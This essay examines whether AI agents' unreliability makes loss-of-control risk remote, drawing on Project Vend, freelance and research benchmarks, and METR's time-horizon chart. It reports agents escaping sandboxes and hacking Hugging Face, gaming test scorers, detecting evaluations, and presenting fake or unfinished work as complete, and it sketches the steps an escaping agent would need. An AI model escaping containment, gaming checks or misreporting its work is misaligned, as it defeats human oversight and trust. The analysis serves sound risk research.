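# Are Today's AI Agents Too Incompetent to Pose Serious Autonomy Risks?

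## What is the incompetence argument, and who makes it?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to pursue a goal someone gives it, taking many steps in a row without a person directing each one. Autonomy risk is the risk that an agent causes serious harm by acting outside what its operators intended or permitted. According to the incompetence argument, agents fail too often at real tasks for the gravest form of this risk, loss of control, to be a serious present concern.

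Loss of control means that people cannot stop or correct AI systems, or can do so only with great difficulty. Definitions differ in how severe the failure must be. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview by the Institute for Security and Technology about its own study, uses a broader definition, which requires only that a model strays from its authorised limits and its operator can no longer prevent or contain the result. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, plots 12 scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence, and sorts them into "deviation", "bounded" and "strict" loss of control. These categories are useful here because a critic can dismiss strict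 loss of control and still accept that deviations already happen.

Most of the critics' evidence concerns reliability, meaning how consistently an agent succeeds at a task rather than whether it can ever do it. An agent that finishes a job in three runs out of ten has shown that it can do the job, but few employers would let it work unsupervised.

### The three premises

Critics rarely set the argument out in steps, but it needs three premises to work:

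1. Serious loss of control requires an agent to carry out long, hard plans reliably.
2. Today's agents cannot do that.
3. The gap will last, or it will close visibly enough to leave people time to respond.

The first premise is appealing because of what an agent would have to do to escape correction. It would need to copy itself onto computers that its developer does not control, find a way to pay for them, avoid detection, and keep all this up while people tried to shut it down. A mistake at any stage could end the attempt. Suppose the plan has *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, and no mistake can be undone. The chance of completing the plan is then *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, a plan of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time and a plan of 500 steps less than 1% of the time. Since 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun has used the same formula to argue against language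 models in general, treating each word of output as a step.

The formula's result depends heavily on the assumption that mistakes are permanent. If the agent notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten, its effective success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the 500-step plan succeeds about 61% of the time. On a ten-step task, the same improvement would raise the success rate only from 90% to 99%. The arithmetic that supports the second premise therefore casts doubt on the third, because a modest gain in error correction that is barely noticeable on short tasks can make hopeless long plans feasible.

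The word "visibly" is also doubtful. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release. The authors IST interviewed expect control to slip away over time, which seems to support the third premise, but they describe the process with Hemingway's line "Gradually, and then suddenly," which suggests that the last stage could be fast.

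Each premise could be false even if the others are true. If the first is false, agents' incompetence offers little reassurance even while it lasts. If only the third is false, their incompetence is reassuring for now, and critics and safety researchers disagree about when agents will become competent.

### From ChaosGPT to the "year of agents"

In March 2023 the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, an open-source program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 model in a loop. The model broke a goal into tasks, attempted one, reviewed the result and wrote the next task. The program drew enormous interest, but users soon found that it got stuck repeating steps, lost track of what it had already done and ran up bills.

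Within days, an anonymous user launched a variant called ChaosGPT, with instructions that included destroying humanity. It searched the web for the most powerful nuclear weapon ever built, tried to enlist another model as a helper, and posted threats on Twitter, but nothing came of these efforts. Critics saw it as a nearly ideal example of an agent that had the worst possible goal but was bad at pursuing it.

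Expectations then again exceeded what agents could do. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Kevin Weil, then the company's chief product officer, predicted that in 2025 ChatGPT would move from answering questions to doing things in the world for its users. Others in the industry called 2025 the "year of agents".

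Agents did improve in 2025, though not on that scale. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, but by August he judged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress on software tasks had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. According to Bengio and colleagues, agents at the end of the year could reliably complete some tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. They still had trouble recovering from basic errors in longer workflows, and the odds of completing a long plan depend heavily on that ability. They also did badly in trials of paid work.

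The most authoritative statement of the second premise comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It was published on 3 February 2026 (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" but are improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. According to a summary by the security association ASIS, experts disagree about the future, with some calling loss of control implausible and others thinking it likely enough to matter.

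That judgement rests on evidence published before December 2025, so it covers none of the models released in 2026. It also came five months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The more recent *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) finds "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios. It recommends continuing to monitor the abilities that would make such scenarios possible, particularly as models become more autonomous. The finding is far from ruling these scenarios out, and it gives regulators with limited budgets a reason to keep spending some money on the problem.

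### The critics and their reasons

Most of the argument comes from five positions. By late 2026, few if any of the people who hold them still offer all three premises together as a reason not to worry.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has argued for years that language models are unreliable and that making them larger does not fix this. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a May 2026 response to a chart from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, he credited much of the recent improvement to tools built around the model, such as code interpreters and verification software. These tools work best in programming and mathematics, where a machine can check the answer. Marcus saw no reason to expect the same gains in fields without such checks, and concluded that there was "no need (yet?) to panic".

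The best reply is that the diagnosis is right but may not be relevant. Companies use the whole system, including its tools, so which component produced the improvement matters little for risk. And if progress is fastest where success is easy to verify, some dangerous skills are among the fastest to improve, including breaking into computers, since an attack either gets in or does not.

In the autumn of 2026, Marcus treated the unreliability of AI agents as a reason for concern, even though he doubted that AI would wipe out humanity. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejected predictions of extinction by 2030. He wrote that he does not believe machines are trying to take over, "at least not at present nor anytime soon", and complained that nobody has explained how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone. A month later, after Anthropic disclosed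 that its agents had taken unintended actions, Marcus (2026) compared agents to cars with defective brakes in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reported that Marcus warned on television that same week that AI would lead to deaths. By late November, in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, Marcus (2026) was arguing that what matters is whether people can control the models and whether the models have unrestricted access to the internet, rather than how powerful they are.

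Marcus has changed his position less than it seems, since he was already calling language models reckless and hard to control in December 2022. He accepts the second premise but rejects the first for harms short of takeover, arguing that the agents are dangerous because they are unreliable. He expects superintelligence eventually but disputes when it will arrive, and he doubts that it would lead to extinction.

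LeCun comes much closer to denying the risk itself. He won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and left Meta to found AMI Labs, where he is building what he calls world models. These are internal models of how things behave, which a system can use to predict the consequences of an action before taking it. LeCun thinks that learning to predict text gives language models no proper basis for planning. At a conference in July 2026, he explained why he considers them a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

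An obvious objection is that these systems have since done a lot without the part LeCun says they lack. Later in 2026, OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. LeCun's defenders can reply that mathematics involves only symbols and that a toddler still knows more about how a cup falls, and they may be right. But an agent that steals passwords or copies files also works with symbols, so weak physical common sense would not obviously stop it.

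LeCun's lack of concern no longer depends on agents being incompetent. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he blamed the rogue-agent incidents of 2026, including the one involving Hugging Face, on poor oversight and "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which laboratories run agents. He said the agents did what people had asked of them and the incidents were "totally preventable". That can be true even of highly competent agents. But poor security can also be a reason for concern. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher had just named the laboratories' weak grasp of security as a main reason why AI may do "great harm to the world". LeCun and the researcher agree that the sandboxes are flawed but differ on whether the companies will fix them in time, a disagreement that measuring agents' skill can't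 resolve.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led the computer-vision team for Tesla's Autopilot, disputes how soon agents will become competent. In a talk from about 2023, summarised in AI寒武纪's *Karpathy最新Agent观点*, he compared agents to self-driving cars, for which a demonstration drive around the block is easy but a product takes ten years. In 2016 he and colleagues at OpenAI had tried and failed to train agents to book flights and order food with a keyboard and mouse. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to expect a "decade of agents" rather than a "year of agents". He said the agents of the day lacked intelligence, could not use a computer well and did not retain what they learned. He also described a "march of nines", in which going from 90% to 99% reliability takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%.

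Karpathy's argument does not deny the danger, and in the same interview he said he expected a gradual loss of control and understanding as automation spread through society. The strongest objection to his timetable is that extra nines of reliability matter to companies that could lose customers. A self-driving car must be nearly perfect before a company can sell rides in it, but a research assistant can fail often and still be worth running if someone checks its work. Karpathy seems to see value in such agents. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic to build a team that uses its Claude models to speed up research on training new ones, according to 杨 (2026), in *卡帕西辟谣：我没从Anthropic离职*, a Chinese news report on his denial that he had since left. Taking the job does not retract his estimate of a decade, but he is now working to shorten it.

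Patel has completely changed his mind. In 2025 he was the best-known proponent of the view that agents are held back by their inability to learn on the job. A new employee improves over six months of corrections and small failures, while a model starts each session with the abilities it had at release, plus any notes someone gives it. Early in 2026 he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) moved his estimate to 2030 at the latest and thought 2027 was possible.

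Patel changed his conclusion but kept most of his old view. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still holds that models are worse than people at almost everything, and remarks that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot edit his videos. He now thinks one narrow skill is enough, because AI research, like mathematics, offers scores that a machine can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Agents that excel at raising those scores would produce better general models, and those models might learn on the job. He still accepts the second of the three premises but no longer accepts the third.

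Cindy Wu objects to the weak point in Patel's argument. She says he assumes researchers have a measure that models cannot game, when choosing one is most of the work in AI research. Patel replies that good measures already exist, and he suggests another, which is how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. His reply shows how researchers could recognise progress on general learning, but not that agents can make that progress.

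Others have moved further than Patel. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, a safety researcher, sees a meaningful risk of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. Even the remaining sceptics about speed hold fairly similar views. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an explosion in AI capabilities produces systems better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They agreed that a plan is needed at either probability.

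Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make the version of the argument least vulnerable to a sudden jump in ability, because it does not depend on agents staying incompetent. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes a model's capability, meaning what it can do in a laboratory, from its power, meaning what people allow it to do. They argue that harm arises mostly in deployment, where institutions can use audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and "least privilege", the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires. Before a company trusts an agent with anything important, the agent has to prove itself on tasks that matter less, which filters out incompetent agents, such as those that misread instructions. As the critical response *AI is Not Normal Technology* recounts, Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of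 controlling AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not deny that AI can cause serious accidents, and both contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They reject the usual picture of the danger, including superintelligence, which they consider incoherent as usually described. So they disagree with safety researchers more about where risk comes from than about when it arrives. They have held to their thesis, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* announces a book-length version for 2027.

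The reply with the most evidence is that laboratories run their newest agents themselves before any cautious customer can try them on less important jobs. The agents that hacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's own, and the company had meant to confine them. By some accounts, laboratories are careless with the agents they run. In an interview that Marcus quotes, David Robinson, a former AI-company employee, said that internal safeguards were "nowhere near what the world expects for a nuclear power facility". Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a sandbox an agent can escape violates the principle of least privilege, and that they have always recommended tighter access rules. But that answer is reassuring only if laboratories adopt those rules for their own agents before the agents become good enough to get around them.

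## How often do agents fail at real work?

The second premise of the incompetence argument is that today's agents cannot reliably carry out long, hard plans. Its best-known support comes from trials in which researchers gave agents ordinary jobs and recorded what went wrong. Many of these trials date from 2025 and used models that their developers have since replaced several times, so the scores are now useful mainly as a baseline. The failures are still informative because only some of them have become less common in newer models.

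### Project Vend

In spring 2025 Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices, chat with customers on Slack and ask Andon Labs staff to restock the shelves.

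The business lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual products and refused orders for sensitive items. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It bought a large number of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Employees repeatedly talked it into giving discounts. When one of them pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because nearly all its customers were Anthropic staff, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

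On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After people objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to email Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded a meeting with that team, but no such meeting took place. Anthropic could not explain what set off the episode or how the agent recovered.

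Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that went much better. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 took over the shop, which expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and keep records on customers. One of the most useful changes was a rule that it must check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. A second agent, added as chief executive to impose discipline, helped little. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and so had the same blind spots.

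Claudius remained easy to fool. It and its chief executive were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

Project Vend was a loosely controlled experiment. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions together, and staff had begun to tire of haggling, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from a better model. The customers were also unusually mischievous, but critics can fairly reply that an agent trying to escape human control would face people far more determined to trick it than office workers who wanted discounts.

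### Office tasks and freelance projects

TheAgentCompany, a benchmark released in December 2024 by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere, gave agents 175 tasks in a simulated software firm. The firm had its own chat system, file storage and code repository, and language models played the colleagues. The best agent at release, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fully completed 24% of the tasks. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the record to about 30%, which led to a widely repeated claim that agents fail at 70% of office work. Agents did better at programming than at administration and finance, although most people would find the programming harder. One agent could not find the colleague it needed on the chat system, so it gave another user that colleague's name.

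Those scores are out of date, and the Remote Labor Index is a harder test with much newer results. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built it with Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, from 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. The projects include animation, architecture, product design, audio editing and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human evaluators compare it with the freelancer's version and count the project as a success only if a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good.

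When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, the equivalent of 6 out of 240. Evaluators judged 45.6% of the failures to be of poor quality, often childlike, and 35.7% to be incomplete. Another 17.6% had technical faults such as corrupt or empty files, and 14.8% were inconsistent, as when a house changed shape from one view to the next. (Some projects failed in more than one way.)

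The record has since risen about sixteenfold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026. In November its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 41.3%, or about 99 of 240 projects. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, compares this with 21.3% for Anthropic's smaller Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score has doubled roughly every three months. That pace must soon end, because two more doublings would take the score past 100%.

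In May 2026, Gary Marcus predicted that Claude Mythos would score under 20% on the index. The only Mythos model then was a preview with restricted access. Its successor, Mythos 5, is identical to Fable 5 except for the limits on what Fable's users can do, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Fable 5's score of 15.8% therefore suggests that Marcus was right about the preview. Mythos 5.2, released six months later, shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms. That model scored more than twice Marcus's ceiling, so he would have been badly wrong about it.

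Some of the improvement came from a more generous set-up. The agents of 2025 had a budget of $30 per project. By July the testers allowed $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, along with up to 24 hours and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. They also added a second agent to criticise each draft, because agents tended to be too optimistic about their own work. Comparing October with July therefore overstates how much the models themselves improved, but the July results are a fair measure of what a well-equipped agent can do, which is what matters for risk.

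One finding from July is that agents did no worse on these projects when the work had taken the freelancer longer. This is evidence against the simple calculation that every additional step lowers the chance of success. Agents could produce digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they failed at short jobs such as transcribing music. The Center for AI Safety concludes that how long a job takes a person is a poor guide to its difficulty across such varied work, although it is a better guide in programming.

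Another finding supports the critics. The testers built an automated judge, itself an agent, to replace the human evaluators, and tuned it until it agreed with them on older models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas humans had accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that was supposed to show its 3D model. The picture came from an image generator, and the actual model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this, and operating such software is one of the things agents do worst. An agent working alone has the same difficulty judging its own work.

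### METR's developer trial

Critics also cite a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, although they had predicted it would make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

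METR's study appeals to critics because randomised evidence on AI at work was rare and METR isn't known for playing down what AI can do. The gap it found between how much time people believed AI saved them and the measured effect also casts doubt on enthusiastic accounts of AI's time savings.

METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, suggests the opposite. In the raw data, developers who returned from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up and that the true gain is probably larger than the data show. Some developers declined to take part or held back tasks because they did not want to work without AI. Others ran several agents at once, so the time spent on any one task was no longer a good measure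 of their speed. METR now considers the trial's design unreliable and is looking for alternatives.

We would learn little about autonomous agents from even a perfect trial of this kind. It measures how fast a person works with a helper, and the 19% includes time spent writing instructions, waiting for output and correcting it to the standard of a project the developer knows well. An agent could finish half of those tasks alone and still slow down an expert who has to check all of them. Conversely, a tool that only completes lines of code may save time without being able to do anything unsupervised. The trial does show that skilled people can misjudge how much AI is helping them, which should worry anyone who relies on those people to supervise it.

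### Newer tests on research work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested agents on its own employees' work. In February, senior researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his job, and the models failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), published in October, reports on a broader set of tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and the graders applied the standards Epoch uses for its staff. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each earned an average of 65% of the available marks.

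A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two score almost the same on Epoch's general index of AI capability. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

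An average of 82% with no task up to standard is what one would expect from agents that do most of a job well but get something important wrong each time. An employer may need someone to spend most of a day finding and fixing the remaining 18%. These failures support the incompetence argument only if a harmful plan could not succeed without the parts that agents get wrong.

OpenAI has data on a much larger body of work, namely the tasks its researchers hand to coding agents every day. It published new figures on 18 November in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

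| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are estimates of how often agents finished the task without human intervention. Success rates also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

The success rates in the table fall less on longer tasks than they would if errors accumulated steadily. If agents made fatal mistakes at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. A 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would then imply about 21% on the longer ones, but the actual rate was 35%. For March, the same calculation gives 5%, but the actual rate was 13%. Either agents recover from many of their mistakes, or researchers delegate a long task only when they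 expect it to go well. The published figures can't separate these explanations.

The percentages themselves may be unreliable. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether a task had succeeded and left out cases with an uncertain outcome, according to its earlier September report, *Research acceleration* (2026). Such a grader can be far too generous, as the automated judge on the Remote Labor Index was, although that judge did rank the models in nearly the right order. So the rise since March is more trustworthy than the exact level. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and if they have delegated harder tasks as the agents improved, the figures understate the progress.

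In September OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's definition includes human direction, which helps reconcile the claim with a 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention. Researchers evidently find agents worth using even with this supervision. By mid-August their agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers now use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day.

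So the second premise is still true in its plain form, though it was much more clearly true a year ago. Without human help, the best agents fail at more than half of each of two sets of tasks: a varied set of freelance projects and the research tasks OpenAI's staff give them.

### Which failures would hinder a harmful plan?

A clumsy logo and a forgotten instruction count equally towards a failure rate, but they would not do equal damage to an agent's plan to escape human control. Most failures in these trials involve poor judgement, lost context, inconsistent work or false reports of success.

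Poor judgement would probably be the greatest obstacle for an agent hiding from its developer, which would have to decide whom to trust, what might attract attention and when to wait. Claudius believed almost anything its customers told it, and in late 2026 Epoch's testers still found models sticking with their first idea. People trying to recover a runaway agent could exploit these weaknesses. But an agent needs little judgement of people to carry out a purely technical attack.

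Losing context matters more the longer a plan lasts. Claudius forgot its decision on discounts within days, and an escaped agent that forgot why it was avoiding a particular server would soon reveal itself. An attack that takes an afternoon doesn't require the agent to remember anything for days. Notes and written procedures also helped Claudius a good deal, and an agent can write those for itself.

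Inconsistency ruins an architect's drawings because the client needs every view to match. It would equally ruin a plan in which a single mistake exposes the agent. When a failed attempt has no consequences, as when an agent tries a list of stolen passwords, inconsistency only slows the work.

False reports of success are harder to classify because they can hurt either the agent or its overseers. An agent that wrongly believes it has copied itself to another computer has defeated its own plan. But GPT-5.5's picture of the bathroom was good enough to mislead anyone who did not open the 3D file. An agent that can pass off unfinished work as finished may also be able to pass off forbidden work as routine. Critics who count every faked result as proof of incompetence therefore miss that some are evidence of risk.

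The long technical projects of 2026 show what agents can do when their surroundings make up for these weaknesses. In November Anthropic announced that its newest model had produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Mathematicians proved the theorem in the 1990s, but a computer-checked proof spells out the argument fully enough for a program to verify every step. The November proof involved about 1,000 agents, according to Hinchcliffe. An earlier version, which Anthropic published in September, took dozens of agents 11 days under the direction of one researcher.

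These agents had much less need for the qualities that Claudius lacked. Human mathematicians had already found the proof, so the agents needed less judgement about what to do next. The completed work was stored exactly in files, so no agent had to remember all of it. The checking program rejected every faulty step, so it would immediately catch an agent's false claim of success, and the agent could try again. Under those conditions, a team of unreliable agents can complete an extremely long task.

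Some recent successes fit this explanation less well. Anthropic also reports that the model solved two open problems in black hole physics and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. It is at least clear whether a device works, but nobody had a finished argument for the model to follow on the physics problems.

Some parts of a harmful plan are more like the proof than the shop, because the agent can quickly tell whether an attempt worked. A break-in either succeeds or fails, and a copied file either runs on the new machine or doesn't. Staying hidden gives no such feedback, because the first sign of a mistake may be that someone has shut the agent down. Paying for computers every month and dealing with suspicious people would require the abilities that Claudius most clearly lacked. On this evidence, agents are considerably closer to being able to break out of a sandbox than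 to surviving for long outside one.

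## Is the incompetence likely to last?

The third premise of the incompetence argument is that agents will either stay unreliable for a long time or improve visibly enough for people to respond. Much of the dispute over this premise concerns METR's chart of AI agents' time horizons against their release dates. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that METR predicts the agent will complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

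### How METR computes a time horizon

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded.

Each agent then makes six separate attempts at every task, and a program scores the results. METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating, since agents sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the work. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which relates the agent's chance of success, *p*, to the logarithm of the task's length, *t*:

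log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here α reflects how capable the agent is, and β is how much its odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A 16-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent can't reach a long horizon by doing many short jobs, because METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks. The people METR times are also new to each task, so someone already familiar with the project would probably need less time.

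The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model of how an agent's reliability falls as tasks get longer. It assumes that the agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, where a task's length is the time a human would need to complete it. If the agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, its chance of success halves with every additional 16 hours, so its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is 0.5^(*t*/16). The model gives it an 80% chance of success on a task of about 5 hours and a 99% chance on one of about 14 minutes.

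METR does not measure the 99% level, because doing so would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The 14-minute figure is therefore a prediction of Ord's model, and there are reasons to doubt it. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. If length alone set the odds and every attempt were independent, an agent would get the same result on all its attempts at a task about 60% of the time, but this happened 83% of the time.

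An agent's success rate can fall as tasks get longer because mistakes accumulate, as Ord assumes, or because more of the long tasks require something the agent can't do at all. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that repeated runs of the same task can distinguish these explanations, but a time-horizon curve can't. The cause matters for risk because an agent that fails at random will probably succeed if it can keep trying. If the agent lacks a necessary skill, retrying won't help, but on a plan that requires only skills it has, it could be far more reliable than its average success rate suggests.

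### How fast is the horizon growing?

METR's estimate of the doubling time, the period in which the horizon of the best agents doubles, has become much shorter:

| Estimate published | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | about 7 months | about 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | about 4.3 months | about 7 times |
| November 2026 | about 3.6 months | about 10 times |

The table exaggerates the acceleration because its figures cover different periods. The first covers models released since 2019, and the second only those released since 2023. When METR revised its tasks in January, its estimated doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but for models released since 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131. So roughly half of the drop from seven months to 4.3 came from leaving out the early years, and the other half from changing the tasks.

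The long tasks were also the least well measured. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the others. By May it was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It gives the doubling time as 3.6 months.

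That pace has surprised people who study the trend. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, and gave only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours, roughly a working week. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) did not take the 12 hours literally but already considered her forecast much too conservative.

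Another forecast from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding success). METR's November figures show no slowdown yet, but the forecast also covers 2027.

### Does the chart measure the right thing?

In May, Gary Marcus objected to the chart, arguing that 50% is a low bar, that the tasks are mostly about software, and that nothing guarantees an exponential trend will continue.

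METR responds to the concern that 50% success is a low bar by noting that 80% horizons have grown at a similar rate, and it expects the same at higher success rates. If Ord's model is right, the 99% horizon is always about 1/69 of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then need its horizon to double about six times before it could complete 16-hour tasks 99% of the time. That would take 22 months at the latest growth rate and about three and a half years at the original one. This fits Andrej Karpathy's "march of nines", since each extra nine of reliability on a task of fixed length would need a horizon about ten times as long, which now takes a year. So the low bar is a good reason to expect a delay, but probably of years rather than decades.

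Marcus has a stronger point about software. METR itself expects horizons to differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work, though it has found similar exponential trends in several other fields. In some fields the measure hardly works, because the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to whether agents will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite one earlier study that found this for understanding videos and another that found it for a broad range of jobs. The Remote Labor Index found the same for freelance projects.

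*How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post by the pseudonymous shash42, adds that many of the tasks that then mattered most were in cybersecurity and machine learning, which AI companies deliberately train their models to do. Only 14 tasks fell in the crucial range of lengths, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's horizon. This is a good argument against using the chart to predict how agents will do in a law office. It offers much less reassurance about autonomy risk, because hacking is one of the skills that companies train.

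On whether the trend will continue, METR replies that an exponential has fitted the data better than a curve that levels off. But it acknowledges that the early part of a levelling curve looks exponential, and that small changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. Marcus is right that the chart can't show when growth will stop, but it also gives no reason to expect that soon.

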